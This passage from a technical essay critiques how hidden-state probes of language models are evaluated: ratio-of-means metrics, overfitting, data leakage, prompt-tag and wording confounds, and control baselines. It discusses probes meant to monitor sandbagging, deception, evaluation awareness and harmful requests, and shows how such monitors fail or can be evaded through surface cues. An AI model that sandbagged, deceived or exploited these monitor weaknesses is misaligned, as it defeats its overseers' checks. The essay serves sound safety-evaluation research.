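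*CF-HoT Weights* also lists a separation ratio of exactly 999× for seven probes, which cover qualities such as depth and coherence. Seven independent measurements would not agree to three digits. The program may cap the ratio at 999, or it may divide means that it has rounded to 0.999 and 0.001. In either case, the figure shows little more than that the negatives' average score was close to zero.

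### What a ratio of means leaves out

Suppose every positive example scores 0.51 and every negative scores 0.49. A threshold of 0.50 classifies all of them correctly and the AUROC is 1, but the ratio of means is only 1.04.

More worryingly, a poor probe can have a large separation ratio. For example, a probe that outputs only 1 (yes) or 0 (no) might flag 12.5% of the positives and 0.1% of the negatives. Its mean scores would be 0.125 and 0.001, giving a ratio of 125, but it would miss seven in eight positives and have an AUROC of 0.56.

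The ratio also depends on where zero falls on the scale. Adding 0.1 to every score would reduce CF-HoT's ratio from 125 to about 10, although every token would keep its rank and a threshold raised by 0.1 would flag the same tokens.

More confident scores, by contrast, raise the ratio. Suppose a linear probe gives every repeating token 0.998 and every other token 0.008. Doubling its weights w and its constant b doubles the raw score fed into the sigmoid function, which moves the two outputs to about 0.999996 and 0.000065. The ratio rises from about 125 to above 15,000, but the probe is no better at telling the tokens apart. Longer training often pushes a classifier's outputs towards 0 and 1 in this way.

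CF-HoT's own training record shows how unstable the ratio is:

| Training step | Mean score, repeating tokens | Mean score, other tokens | Ratio | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.946 | 0.076 | 12× | 0.96 |
| 4,000 | 0.997 | 0.014 | 71× | 0.99 |
| 5,000 | 0.998 | 0.008 | 125× | above 0.99 |
| 6,000 | 0.999 | 0.021 | 48× | above 0.99 |

Between steps 5,000 and 6,000, the gap between the means shrank by about 1%, from 0.990 to 0.978, while the ratio fell by 62%. Almost all of that drop came from the denominator, which rose by 0.013. Rounding also matters at this scale. A mean reported as 0.008 could be anywhere between 0.0075 and 0.0085, so the ratio could be anywhere from 117 to 133.

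LoganResearch calls step 5,000 optimal and attributes the later fall to overfitting, meaning that the probe had begun to memorise its training examples. Overfitting normally raises scores on the training data and lowers them on new data, so the fall is a sign of overfitting only if the scores come from separate data. In that case, Napolitano used that data to pick the best of four checkpoints, and its score is probably somewhat too high.

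### When the behaviour is rare

For a probe that only answers yes or no, the ratio of means does have a clear meaning. The mean score of the positives is then the recall, and the mean score of the negatives is the false positive rate. Dividing them gives the likelihood ratio, the factor by which an alarm raises the odds that the behaviour is present:

odds after an alarm = likelihood ratio × odds before

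Suppose such a probe has a recall of 0.998 and a false positive rate of 0.008, to match CF-HoT's means. If one case in 1,000 is positive, the odds before the alarm are 1 to 999. The alarm multiplies them by 125, which gives odds of about 1 to 8 and a precision of 11%. In 100,000 cases, the probe would flag nearly all of the 100 positives and about 799 harmless cases.

| Share of cases that are positive | Precision |
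|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 93% |
| 1 in 100 | 56% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11% |

The top row applies to a probe tested on equal numbers of positives and negatives, but the rows nearer the bottom apply to a gate for a rare behaviour. These precisions are for one decision per case, and a gate that decides at every token has many more chances to raise a false alarm.

CF-HoT's scores can take any value between 0 and 1, so their means don't determine the false positive rate. For example, the mean score for negatives would be 0.008 if they all scored 0.008, or if 0.8% of them scored 1 and the rest scored 0. A gate with a threshold of 0.5 would never fire on negatives in the first case, but would fire on 0.8% of them in the second.

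### Behind the 125×

LoganResearch's page lists WikiText-2 as the data but does not mention a test split. The details stored with the later probes for depth, coherence and similar qualities don't include a held-out score either. *CF-HoT Universal Probe Loader*, the project's code for running them, looks up the training step, the separation and the loss. The 125× ratio may therefore describe how well the probe fits its training examples.

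An F1 above 0.99 is hard to believe for the label on that page, which is whether the current token recurs within the next 32. Commas are easy to predict, but nobody who has read only "The bridge" can know whether "bridge" will recur within 32 tokens. A probe that is almost always right about such words must get its information from somewhere else. Perhaps Napolitano scored the probe on text it had memorised during training, or perhaps the code computes the label from the preceding 32 tokens, which the model can look up through attention.

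The language model also changed while the probe trained. The settings list separate learning rates for the probe and for a LoRA adapter, a set of extra weights that changes how the model computes its hidden states. The published adapter file is 218 megabytes, 26 times the size of the probe. Training both together can change the hidden states so that the label becomes easy to read from them. The page concludes that the original model "knows" it is about to repeat itself, but the result would at most show this for the model with its adapter. *CF-HoT Universal Probe Loader* runs the same repetition probe on the standard Llama model without the adapter, so the 125× ratio may not hold there.

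*Adaptive Repetition Controller (ARC)*, another preprint record for the project, also concludes from the 125× ratio that states which lead to repetition are linearly separable in a small projection of the hidden states. The probe can't show this because it passes the 16 projected numbers through a small nonlinear network. A linear classifier on the same 16 numbers would have tested the claim directly.

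*ARC-8B* also compares projection sizes. The separation ratio rises from 45× with 4 dimensions to 125× with 16 and 129× with 64, and Napolitano chose 16 because larger projections added little. But by the page's own formula, a ratio of 5 already corresponds to an AUROC of 0.9999997 for bell-shaped scores. By that measure, 4 dimensions would have been more than enough, and the comparison gives no reason to use 16.

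The system does seem to reduce repetition. With CF-HoT running, the repetition rate fell from 33.9% to 17.5%, and the share of distinct two-word sequences rose from 0.836 to 0.976. *ARC-8B* reports a larger drop, from 23.4% to 2.1%, on 500 prompts that Napolitano kept out of training. These figures come from generated text, so they don't depend on how anyone defines separation.

The 48% reduction in repetition is weak evidence for the probe, because *Adaptive Repetition Suppression in Language Models via Learned Risk Prediction* reports it relative to a baseline with no penalty at all. A constant penalty on recent tokens would also reduce repetition. LoganResearch lists reductions of "~20-30%" to "~30-40%" for standard methods, but the page gives no prompts or penalty strengths for them. Showing that the probe contributes something would require comparing CF-HoT with a constant penalty that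 changes the text about as much.

Napolitano acknowledges many of the system's limits, but none of the following caveats concerns the 125× figure itself. LoganResearch's page lists five earlier designs that failed and states that the result doesn't validate the geometric theory that inspired the project. In *ARC-8B*, Napolitano warns that the hedging probe causes a meaningful number of false alarms and that the tests cover only one model architecture and only English. In *ARC-Base-8B-Condensed*, Napolitano adds that nobody has independently validated the claims, and leaves the 125× probe off by default. *Consistency Is All You Need* (2026), which covers an earlier version that altered the model's attention, doesn't claim that the system is ready for production and calls for independent replication.

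### Finding separation in noise

A missing test split matters because a probe can separate its own training examples even when the two classes don't differ. Suppose 100 positive and 100 negative examples each consist of 50 random numbers, all drawn from the same bell curve. The averages of the two classes will still differ by chance. A whitened difference of means (the covariance-corrected probe from the previous section) will find the direction in which they differ most relative to the spread.

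The squared d′ that this probe achieves on its own training data, D², has a known average:

E[D²] = (N − 2)/(N − p − 3) · (δ² + pN/(n₁n₂))

Here p is the number of dimensions, n₁ and n₂ are the class sizes, N is their sum, and δ is the true distance between the classes, on the same scale as d′. The term pN/(n₁n₂) comes from chance differences between the sample means. The fraction in front accounts for errors in estimating the covariance from a small sample. In the example, δ is 0 and the formula gives 198/147 × 1 ≈ 1.35. This corresponds to a d′ of about 1.16 and an apparent AUROC of 0.79, while the AUROC on new data would be 0.5.

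With the same 200 random examples, more dimensions make the illusion stronger:

| Dimensions | Expected D² | Apparent d′ | Apparent AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 1.35 | 1.16 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 4.08 | 2.02 | 0.92 |
| 150 | 12.6 | 3.56 | 0.99 |

Scoring a probe on its training data also exaggerates real differences. If the true distance in the 50-dimensional example were 1, the best possible probe would have an AUROC of 0.76, but the fitted probe would score about 0.88 on its training data. On new examples it would score below 0.76, because its direction is partly a fit to noise. More training data reduces this exaggeration. With 10,000 examples per class, a probe fitted to 50 dimensions of pure noise would have an AUROC of only 0.53 on the training data.

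With enough dimensions, the separation of the training data becomes perfect. Thomas Cover, an information theorist, worked out exactly when this happens. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many of the 2ᴺ ways to divide N points into two classes a flat boundary through the origin can produce in d dimensions:

C(N, d) = 2 · Σ_{i=0}^{d−1} (N−1 choose i)

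The points have to be in general position, which means that no d of them are linearly dependent. Random points almost always satisfy this.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds the points one at a time. Take any labelling of the existing points that a flat boundary can produce. The new point always falls on one side of such a boundary, so at least one of its two possible labels works. Both work if a boundary can pass exactly through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a point removes one degree of freedom, so this is possible for C(N, d − 1) labellings. Hence:

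C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1)

A linear probe also has a constant b, which lets the boundary move away from the origin and counts as one more dimension, so d is 3 for points on a plane. Three points that don't lie on a line have 2³ = 8 labellings, and a straight line can produce all of them. Four points have 16 labellings, and a line can produce 14. If the four points are the corners of a square, the other two labellings give each diagonal pair its own class, as in the earlier example about correct replies, where no linear probe could work.

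For a hidden state with 4,096 numbers, d is 4,097. A linear probe can therefore perfectly separate up to 4,097 examples in general position, whatever their labels, so it can reach a training AUROC of 1 even on labels assigned by coin toss. At 8,194 examples, twice d, exactly half of all labellings are separable. At 9,000 examples, fewer than one in a trillion are.

If a linear probe at one layer perfectly separated 50,000 training examples, and the examples were not mostly near-copies of one another, luck with random labels would not explain the result. But the probe could still be using a shortcut such as text length.

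Cover also asked when the training data is enough to determine the class of a new point. A point is ambiguous if one boundary that perfectly separates the training data puts it in the positive class and another puts it in the negative class. For random labels that happen to be separable, almost every new point is ambiguous until there are more than twice as many examples as dimensions. With three times as many, half of new points are still ambiguous, and reducing this to a tenth takes eleven times as many. Real probes can need fewer examples because real classes tend to cluster and training methods are more likely to find some boundaries than others, which Cover's calculation doesn't account for.

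CF-HoT can fit far more patterns than a linear probe at one layer. It reads 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers per token, and its 2.1-million-weight compression step can reproduce any linear classifier on them. In *ARC-8B*, Napolitano reports about 50,000 training examples for repetition. If those are in general position, then for any way of labelling them, some setting of the weights fits the labels. Five thousand training steps might not find that setting, but the probe's size does not prevent memorising.

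Careful studies can also report large in-sample distances. Ying and colleagues calculated the Fisher distance, the largest d′ that any linear direction can achieve, for 24 datasets on truthfulness, gender classification and general language tasks. It was above 20 in every condition they tested, which would mean an AUROC of almost exactly 1 if the scores were normally distributed. They estimated it on the half of each dataset used to train the probes, so overfitting probably explains much of it. They judged the probes' performance by AUROC on the other half. They also note that linear probes often fail on closely related datasets, even after a change as small as a negation or a new prompt format.

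### What to report instead

The most useful single number is the AUROC on examples that weren't used to train the probe or to choose its layer, checkpoint or settings. It doesn't change when the scores are rescaled or made more confident, and, unlike precision, it doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is in the test set. Tokens from the same document should all go into either the training set or the test set, because neighbouring tokens have similar hidden states. Developers should also report the number of documents and an uncertainty interval, since 50,000 tokens from 100 articles are much weaker evidence than 50,000 tokens that each come from a different article.

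Researchers who want to show how far apart the classes are can plot both sets of scores or publish the two means with their standard deviations. Readers can then calculate d′, Fisher's ratio or the ratio of means. If CF-HoT had reported the two standard deviations, readers could have determined which formula could have produced its 125× figure.

Retraining the probe on randomly shuffled labels is a check for inflation that takes little compute. In the example with 50 dimensions of noise, the shuffled probe would have an AUROC of about 0.79 on its training data, so an in-sample AUROC of 0.80 for the real probe would be almost no evidence of a signal. If an adapter is trained alongside the probe, it has to be retrained in the shuffled run too, because it can also memorise labels.

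A gate also needs figures for the threshold it will use. Recall r and the false positive rate f should come from the held-out examples, and the share of positive cases π from an estimate of real use:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

If a behaviour occurs once in 1,000 cases, a probe with almost perfect recall needs a false positive rate of about 0.001 for half of its alarms to be correct. The yes/no probe with a ratio of 125 has a false positive rate eight times as high.

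## How held-out accuracy misleads

A held-out test shows whether a probe works on examples it has not seen. But researchers usually make the test set by randomly setting aside part of one dataset, so it contains the same shortcuts as the training data.

Suppose 95% of the sycophantic replies in a dataset contain an exclamation mark and 5% of the honest ones do. A probe that detects only exclamation marks will be right about 95% of the time on any random test set from this data. If the deployed model uses exclamation marks equally often in both kinds of reply, the probe will do no better than guessing. Collecting more data from the same source doesn't help, because the new examples follow the same pattern.

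### Leakage

A random split may not even rule out memorising, because a dataset often contains near-copies, such as paraphrases of one prompt, tokens from one document or several attempts at one problem. If some copies land in the training set and others in the test set, the probe can classify the test copies correctly by memorising the training ones.

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) collected 144,000 attempts at 35,854 hard mathematics problems from each of two Qwen3 models, nearly always four attempts per problem. They trained a probe to predict whether an attempt would end in a correct answer. If 30% of the attempts go into the test set at random, the chance that a test attempt's three companions on the same problem are all there too is 0.3³, or 2.7%. About 97% of test attempts should therefore share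 a problem with a training attempt, and the actual share was 97.6%. A probe could predict the outcome of these attempts by identifying the problem and using the model's success rate on it in the training set.

The leak hardly changed the AUROC, which in the smaller model was 0.817 with the random split and 0.814 with the grouped split, where all attempts at a problem stayed on the same side. It had a much larger effect on a comparison between two kinds of failure. The probe missed a larger share of the failures in which one step had ruined the attempt than of those that stayed recoverable to the end. After statistical controls, this difference was 8.5 percentage points with the random split and 3.7 with the grouped split. The team had decided in advance to count only a difference above 8 points, so the leak would have turned a negative result into a positive one.

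Splitting matched pairs between the training and test sets can instead lower the score. If "The planet Pluto was reclassified as" appears in training with an instruction to be honest, and the same text appears in the test set with an instruction to deceive, a probe that has memorised the topic will mislabel the test example. The score may even fall below 0.5. It is also a poor guide to how the probe would do on a new topic.

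The remedy is to split the data by group, so that everything derived from one problem, document or template goes entirely into either the training set or the held-out set. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) splits by question because it probes every token in a chain of reasoning, and hidden states from the same chain are strongly correlated.

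The group also has to be large enough. In *The Null Token Knows*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) report that probes inside the speech-recognition model Whisper told speech from silence, noise and music with an AUROC of 1.00. They warn that they did not group the clips by source. The speech and most of the other sounds came from different collections of recordings, so the probes may partly have identified the collection.

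### Choosing settings on the test set

Researchers typically try every layer, several ways of pooling tokens and several penalty strengths. If they report the highest test score, that score is biased upwards, because the top-scoring probe usually leads partly by chance.

The bias is easy to calculate for probes that have learned nothing. Their true AUROC is 0.5, and the measured value on n₁ positive and n₀ negative examples scatters around 0.5 with a standard error of:

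SE = √((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₀))

With 50 examples of each class, the AUROC of a probe that performs at chance has a standard error of √(101/30,000) ≈ 0.058. The highest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.07 standard errors above the mean. If the probes on 32 layers all performed at chance and their scores were independent, the best would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.5 + 2.07 × 0.058 = 0.62. The chance that at least one of them would pass a one-sided significance test at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%.

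| Test examples, half positive | Best of 8 settings | Best of 32 settings | Best of 640 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

Thirty-two layers, four pooling rules and five penalties make 640 settings. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the 32 layers amount to fewer independent tries, and the true bias is somewhat below the figures in the table. Picking the best training checkpoint on the test set also inflates the measured accuracy.

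Choosing a probe's threshold on the test cases also tends to understate its false positive rate. If a researcher sets the threshold at the second-highest score among 100 harmless test cases, one case lies above it, so the measured false positive rate is 1%. On new harmless cases from the same source, the rate will average 2/101, or about 2%.

Nested cross-validation avoids the bias by choosing the probe's settings without the test data. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) used it to test whether a small Qwen model's hidden state at the end of a programming task predicts if the code it is about to write will work. In each of 50 repetitions, Di Cicco set aside a random 20% of the 444 tasks, chose the layer and penalty by cross-validation within the other 80%, refitted the probe and scored it once on the tasks set aside. The average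 AUROC was 0.881.

Choosing the layer carelessly would have done little harm here, because all eight candidate layers had cross-validated scores between 0.873 and 0.878. The top-scoring layer changed from run to run, and no layer came first in more than 16 of the 50 runs. The published interval of ±0.008 is too narrow for predicting scores on new tasks, because it measures how the average varies when the same 444 tasks are split in different ways. With so few tasks, the sampling error is closer to ±0.035 by a rough calculation.

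### Prompt tags and telltale text

Grouped splits and nested validation can't remove a shortcut present throughout the dataset. In a 2026 audit, a researcher trained a probe to detect whether a model believes someone is monitoring it. The two conditions differed by a tag in the system prompt that let the model infer whether its developer would use the conversation for training. The probe had an AUROC of 1.00. Deleting the tag cut the AUROC to 0.50, while deleting a random span of the same length barely changed it. The researcher concluded that the probe was tracking the prompt's text rather than the model's beliefs.

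The test cannot fully support that conclusion, because the tag was also the model's evidence that it was being monitored. Without the tag, the two kinds of prompt are the same, so even a perfect detector of the belief would score 0.50. A better test would give the same information in another form, for example by telling the model in an ordinary sentence that trainers will read the conversation. A probe for the belief should still detect this, while a probe for the tag would miss it. Another test could put the tag where it has no bearing on monitoring, such as in a request to explain what the tag means.

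Researchers have used probes to argue that models can tell a test from ordinary use, but test questions usually have a distinctive layout. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* partly separates layout from genre with a two-by-two set of prompts and with rewrites. Its probes mostly responded to the structured layout of benchmarks and failed to generalise across free-form prompts, whatever their style.

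The model may also state its intention in its output. If its reasoning contains "I should get this one wrong", a probe on later tokens can detect sandbagging by picking up on that sentence, and a text search would work just as well. Researchers can check for this by removing such passages, running the remaining text through the model again and comparing the probe's scores.

### Wording

Probes for harmful requests are particularly prone to learning vocabulary and phrasing. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on public collections of harmful and ordinary prompts and consistently got held-out accuracy above 98%. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, scored between 84% and 100% on the same data, mostly above 95%.

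They then had GPT-4o make the harmful prompts harmless while keeping their grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe for harm should have passed these prompts as harmless, but most were flagged. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless versions, accuracy largely recovered. For prompts from the AdvBench collection, the accuracies were:

| Model | Harmful original | Harmless, same phrasing | Harmless, new phrasing |
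|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probe on Llama wrongly flagged 79% of the harmless prompts that kept the original phrasing and 4% of the rephrased ones. Alarming words also caused false positives, at rates of 40% to 80% on harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process.

These results reflect one kind of training data, in which the ordinary prompts came from general collections of instructions and questions. Nothing in that data discouraged the probes from reacting to phrasing. Hard negatives, which Kramár and colleagues included for their cyberattack probes, are meant to discourage this. In the 2026 audit, a direction for refusal scored 0.97 on harmful and harmless prompts that shared their trigger words, while simple text statistics scored 0.59, so hidden states can evidently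 support a better detector.

In *The Illusion of Intent*, the AUROC of probes for malicious intent fell even more steeply, from 1.0 to below 0.10, after highly predictive words were removed. A probe that had merely lost its cue would score about 0.5. An AUROC below 0.10 means that the probe ranked the malicious prompt below the harmless one in more than 90% of pairs, so reversing its scores would give an AUROC above 0.90. Something therefore still separated the two classes, possibly an effect of the deletion itself, for instance if malicious prompts lost more of their words. The paper's other check avoids this problem by using pairs of prompts that share a vocabulary but differ in intent.

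In live use, a probe that relies on vocabulary as a shortcut can wrongly flag specialists' harmless prompts. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) found that probes which score text as it arrives often misclassified harmless prompts containing sensitive biological terms. The paper proposes training the probe to require evidence from several parts of the text before it raises an alarm.

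### Format, date and model identity

If each class in a dataset comes from a different source, a probe can predict the label from anything that distinguishes the sources. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such a dataset in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, because many studies of reasoning have the same design. They took 250 deductive, 250 inductive and 250 abductive (choosing the best explanation) questions, each type from a different benchmark. A probe at layer 32 of Qwen3-14B identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. A probe for the source benchmark inevitably reached 100% too, because the two sets of labels coincide.

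The team then used regression to remove everything in the hidden states that was linearly predictable from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They concluded that format explained the whole separation.

However, the regression would have produced almost the same fall if the model did represent the three kinds of reasoning. Removing the benchmark's effect in effect subtracts each benchmark's average hidden state. Since each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark, this also subtracts each type's average. All three classes end up with nearly the same mean, and a logistic regression on classes with equal means does best by ignoring its input. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove real signal, and they leave a version that removes only option count and length for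 later work. They do show that this kind of dataset can't distinguish a representation of deduction from a representation of one benchmark's style. Telling the two apart would require questions of all three types in the same format.

The date of a question can also make held-out accuracy misleading. A language model has seen no text from after its training cutoff. If a dataset combines easy questions about events before the cutoff with questions about later events, "correct" and "before the cutoff" become nearly the same label, and a probe for correctness can succeed by detecting "2025" in the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) adds obscure questions about earlier events, which the model often gets wrong. It then tests the probe only on questions about events before the cutoff, so the date no longer predicts whether the model is correct.

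A deception detector may learn which model wrote a text rather than whether the text is deceptive. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested sandbagging detectors that read embeddings (vectors that summarise a text) instead of hidden states. The detectors caught 89% of cases when the test mixed several models, but 2% when the honest and deceptive answers came from the same model.

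The team's most useful check was to run the detectors on honest answers from two different models. A lie detector should score both sets about the same, but these detectors separated them accurately. The same check is useful for any hidden-state probe whose positive examples come from a model trained to misbehave and whose negative examples come from the original model. Another method, which compares a model's answers across contexts, caught 67% of sandbagging cases with a 5% false positive rate, so sandbagging was at least partly detectable.

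### Length and position

Length predicts many labels, because hard problems tend to have long descriptions and failing attempts often run long. In Di Cicco's programming tasks, the number of tokens in the prompt predicted success with an AUROC of 0.657. More flexible classifiers that used only length did no better.

To remove the influence of length, Di Cicco used linear regression to predict each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state from the prompt's length, and kept only the remainder. A probe trained on the remainders had an AUROC of 0.842, compared with 0.881 before. Unlike the benchmark labels in the reasoning study, prompt length overlaps only partly with the outcome here, so a real signal can survive the regression. But prompts contain other visible clues to difficulty, and a classifier that reads the words of the task might also spot hard problems well. Di Cicco did not compare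 the probe with such a classifier.

Subhnil and colleagues compared probes with text classifiers, and the result depended on how strong the text classifier was. They described each attempt by eleven features of its text, such as how often the model backtracked and how long its sentences were. They decided in advance that a probe would count as using information from the hidden states only if it beat the best text baseline by 0.05.

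| Predictor of a correct answer | AUROC, 4B model | AUROC, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| Text features, gradient-boosted trees | 0.778 | 0.773 |
| Text features, logistic regression | 0.755 | 0.738 |

The probe's lead over the boosted trees was about 0.04 for both models, below the required margin. If the team had compared the probe only with logistic regression, the lead would have been 0.06 and 0.07, and the probe would have passed. Adding the probe's score to the text features still raised their AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041, so the probe provided some information that those features lacked.

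Position was an even stronger baseline when the task was to find the step at which an attempt became unrecoverable. That step usually comes late, so Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with a rule that always predicts a fixed fraction of the attempt's length. On the 4B model, the rule came within two steps of the correct one 46.9% of the time, and a probe trained for the task did so 46.3% of the time. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. An average of several probes did slightly better than the rule under one of two training settings, and the labels are noisy, so the hidden states may contain more information than these probes found. But a program that rewinds the text to the failing step would gain very little from using one of these probes instead of the rule.

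### Control baselines

Each of these checks required someone to suspect a particular shortcut. Control baselines are more general. They repeat the experiment with one component replaced to measure how much of the score remains.

| Baseline | What it replaces | What a high held-out score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The labels, at random | Information leaks between training and test data |
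| Control task | The labels, with arbitrary but consistent ones | The probe can memorise arbitrary rules |
| Text classifier | The hidden states, with words or a sentence embedding | The visible text gives the label away |
| Layer 0 | The chosen layer, with the input embedding | Individual words are enough |
| Randomly initialised model | The trained weights, with random ones | The probe doesn't need anything the model learned |

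Shuffled labels are most informative on held-out data if the researcher gives all attempts at the same problem the same random label. Suppose there are four attempts at each problem, and they leak across the training and test sets. A probe that recognises problems will then score above 0.5 on the shuffled labels, which reveals the leak. If each attempt gets its own random label instead, the probe will score about 0.5 and the researcher won't notice the leak.

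**Control tasks** measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced them for probes of grammar. They gave every distinct word a random label and kept it wherever the word appeared, so that "cat" might always be a 7. A probe can apply this rule to new sentences only if it has memorised the words. Their measure of quality is:

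selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy when labelling parts of speech.

Selectivity has known weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the ideal probe for a control task is a pure memoriser, which makes the task an odd standard for judging probes of language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity was misleading. Its probing method scored 94.3% on parts of speech and 74.5% on the control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that hidden states contain no information about random labels. They do contain some, because they record which word is present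 and the word determines the label.

A bigger limitation for safety probes is that high selectivity can rule out memorising by the probe but not a confound. A probe that relies on a prompt tag or on words like "bomb" would also have high selectivity, because the shortcut predicts the real labels and not the random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, nevertheless treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states genuinely encode the property.

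**Text classifiers**, from bag-of-words models to classifiers trained on sentence embeddings, are the most direct check for confounds. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* uses baselines based on each question's year, topic, length and keywords, and counts only the probe's improvement over the strongest baseline. A text classifier that matches the probe is usually also the better monitor, since it needs no access to the model's internals.

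The strength of a text classifier affects what comparing it with a probe can show. The text a model has read fully determines its hidden states, so a classifier with unlimited capacity could in principle match any probe by reading the same text. If a probe beats a bag-of-words classifier, this shows only that single words don't explain the probe's score. The hidden states may still encode the property even if the probe loses to a large language model that reads the text.

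**Layer 0** is the embedding of the input, before any layer has combined information from different words. Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, trained probes to distinguish positive from negative adjectives in the small model Gemma 3 1B. At layer 0, the probes classified adjectives absent from training with 100% accuracy, because words like "glorious" and "wonderful" have similar embeddings. Leung then added negation, so that "not terrible" counted as positive and "not wonderful" as negative. Neither the adjective nor "not" alone now determined the label. Accuracy was 50% at layer 0 and reached 100% by layer 8, so the model's layers had combined the adjective with the negation.

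Leung's adjective probe also shows how selectivity can mislead. Its selectivity was 0.73, although the probe was only reading word meanings from the input. That figure is suspiciously high, because a probe trained on shuffled labels should be right half the time on two equal classes, which would limit selectivity to about 0.5. With 48 test prompts built from a few templates, one unlucky shuffle can score far below chance, so averaging over many shuffles would be more reliable.

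A layer-0 test can also fail to detect confounds because the probe reads a token that is the same for every input. Leung averaged the hidden states over each prompt's tokens, but many studies read only the last token, which in a chat format is often the same marker for every prompt. Its embedding is then identical in both classes, so the layer-0 score has to be 0.5 even if the classes are confounded. Borodin and colleagues' speech probes have the same problem. Their layer 0 is the embedding of a fixed starting token, before the decoder has used any of the audio, so its chance-level score couldn't have revealed that the probes were identifying the source of the recordings.

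**A randomly initialised model** has the same architecture as the trained model but has learned nothing. It is a stricter comparison than layer 0 because even random attention mixes information from several words. The improvement Alain and Bengio saw in an untrained network shows how much random layers alone can help a probe, so only the extra accuracy a probe reaches on the trained model can be attributed to training.

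### When a probe beats the text

Some probes pass these tests. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict three things about a request to an AI agent: whether it requires outside information, whether it requires further processing such as a calculation, and whether it requires changing something in the world. They wrote eight versions of each scenario, one for every combination of answers, kept all eight in the same split and chose layers using separate validation data. On the main test, the probes for four open models got all three answers right for 92% to 95% of requests, compared with 83% to 86% for three text classifiers.

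The team also wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. In one, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and the user asks how many it lists. The title suggests a need for live inventory data, but the answer is in the request. On these 220 requests, the probes were right 58% to 62% of the time and the text classifiers 36% to 39%. On the misleading requests about processing, the bag-of-words classifier was right in 44% of yes-or-no decisions, which is worse than chance, while the probe on Llama 3.1 8B was right in 67%.

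These probes evidently used more information than the tested classifiers could get from the text, but they must also have relied partly on surface cues, because misleading wording lowered their scores by 30 to 34 points. The test is fairly small, and language models wrote and screened its requests. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* reports that when researchers trained models to communicate in ciphers that replace individual characters, probes from the original models still detected harmful intent with an AUROC of up to 98.85%. A probe that only recognised the spelling of certain words could hardly have done that.

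A monitor that relies on surface cues can still be useful if the cues persist in use. For exaggerated praise or repetition, the wording is much of the behaviour, so a probe that detects the wording is useful. But suppose a probe for harmful requests catches 95% of those with typical phrasing and 10% of the rest. If nine in ten harmful requests have typical phrasing, it catches 86.5% overall. That figure would fall towards 10% as users learned to avoid the typical phrasing.

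How often a probe raises false alarms also depends on the prompts it receives. The harmless questions with alarming vocabulary that had false positive rates of 40% to 80% are rare in ordinary traffic. If they make up 1% of harmless prompts and the probe flags 60% of them and no other harmless prompts, its overall false positive rate is only 0.6%. Most of its alarms will still be false if fewer than about 0.6% of all prompts are harmful.

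## Testing on new data and setting the threshold

A deployed probe will be used on new topics, writing styles and languages, on much longer conversations, and eventually on a newer version of the model. Testing for this distribution shift requires data that differs from the training set in a known way. For example, a probe trained on English replies needs to be tested on Spanish translations of the same replies, because unrelated Spanish conversations would differ in topic as well as language.

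Researchers with several datasets can train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, did this with 13 public collections of jailbreaks, prompt injections (instructions planted in text that an AI agent reads) and ordinary chat. They ranked each collection's harmful prompts against one shared pool of harmless prompts, because only four collections contained both kinds. They cite earlier work in which the AUROC of classifiers for malicious prompts was 0.08 to 0.16 lower under this kind of test than under ordinary cross-validation.

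Averages over datasets can hide failures on individual ones. David and Fomin added a short instruction after the user's message and read the hidden state at the end of the instruction. Asking the model to classify the message, even with the meaningless labels "A" and "B", raised average AUROC by up to 0.04. Asking it to read the message carefully hardly changed the average for Llama-3.1-8B, but AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.63 on one dataset and rose on others.

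### Deception probes on new datasets

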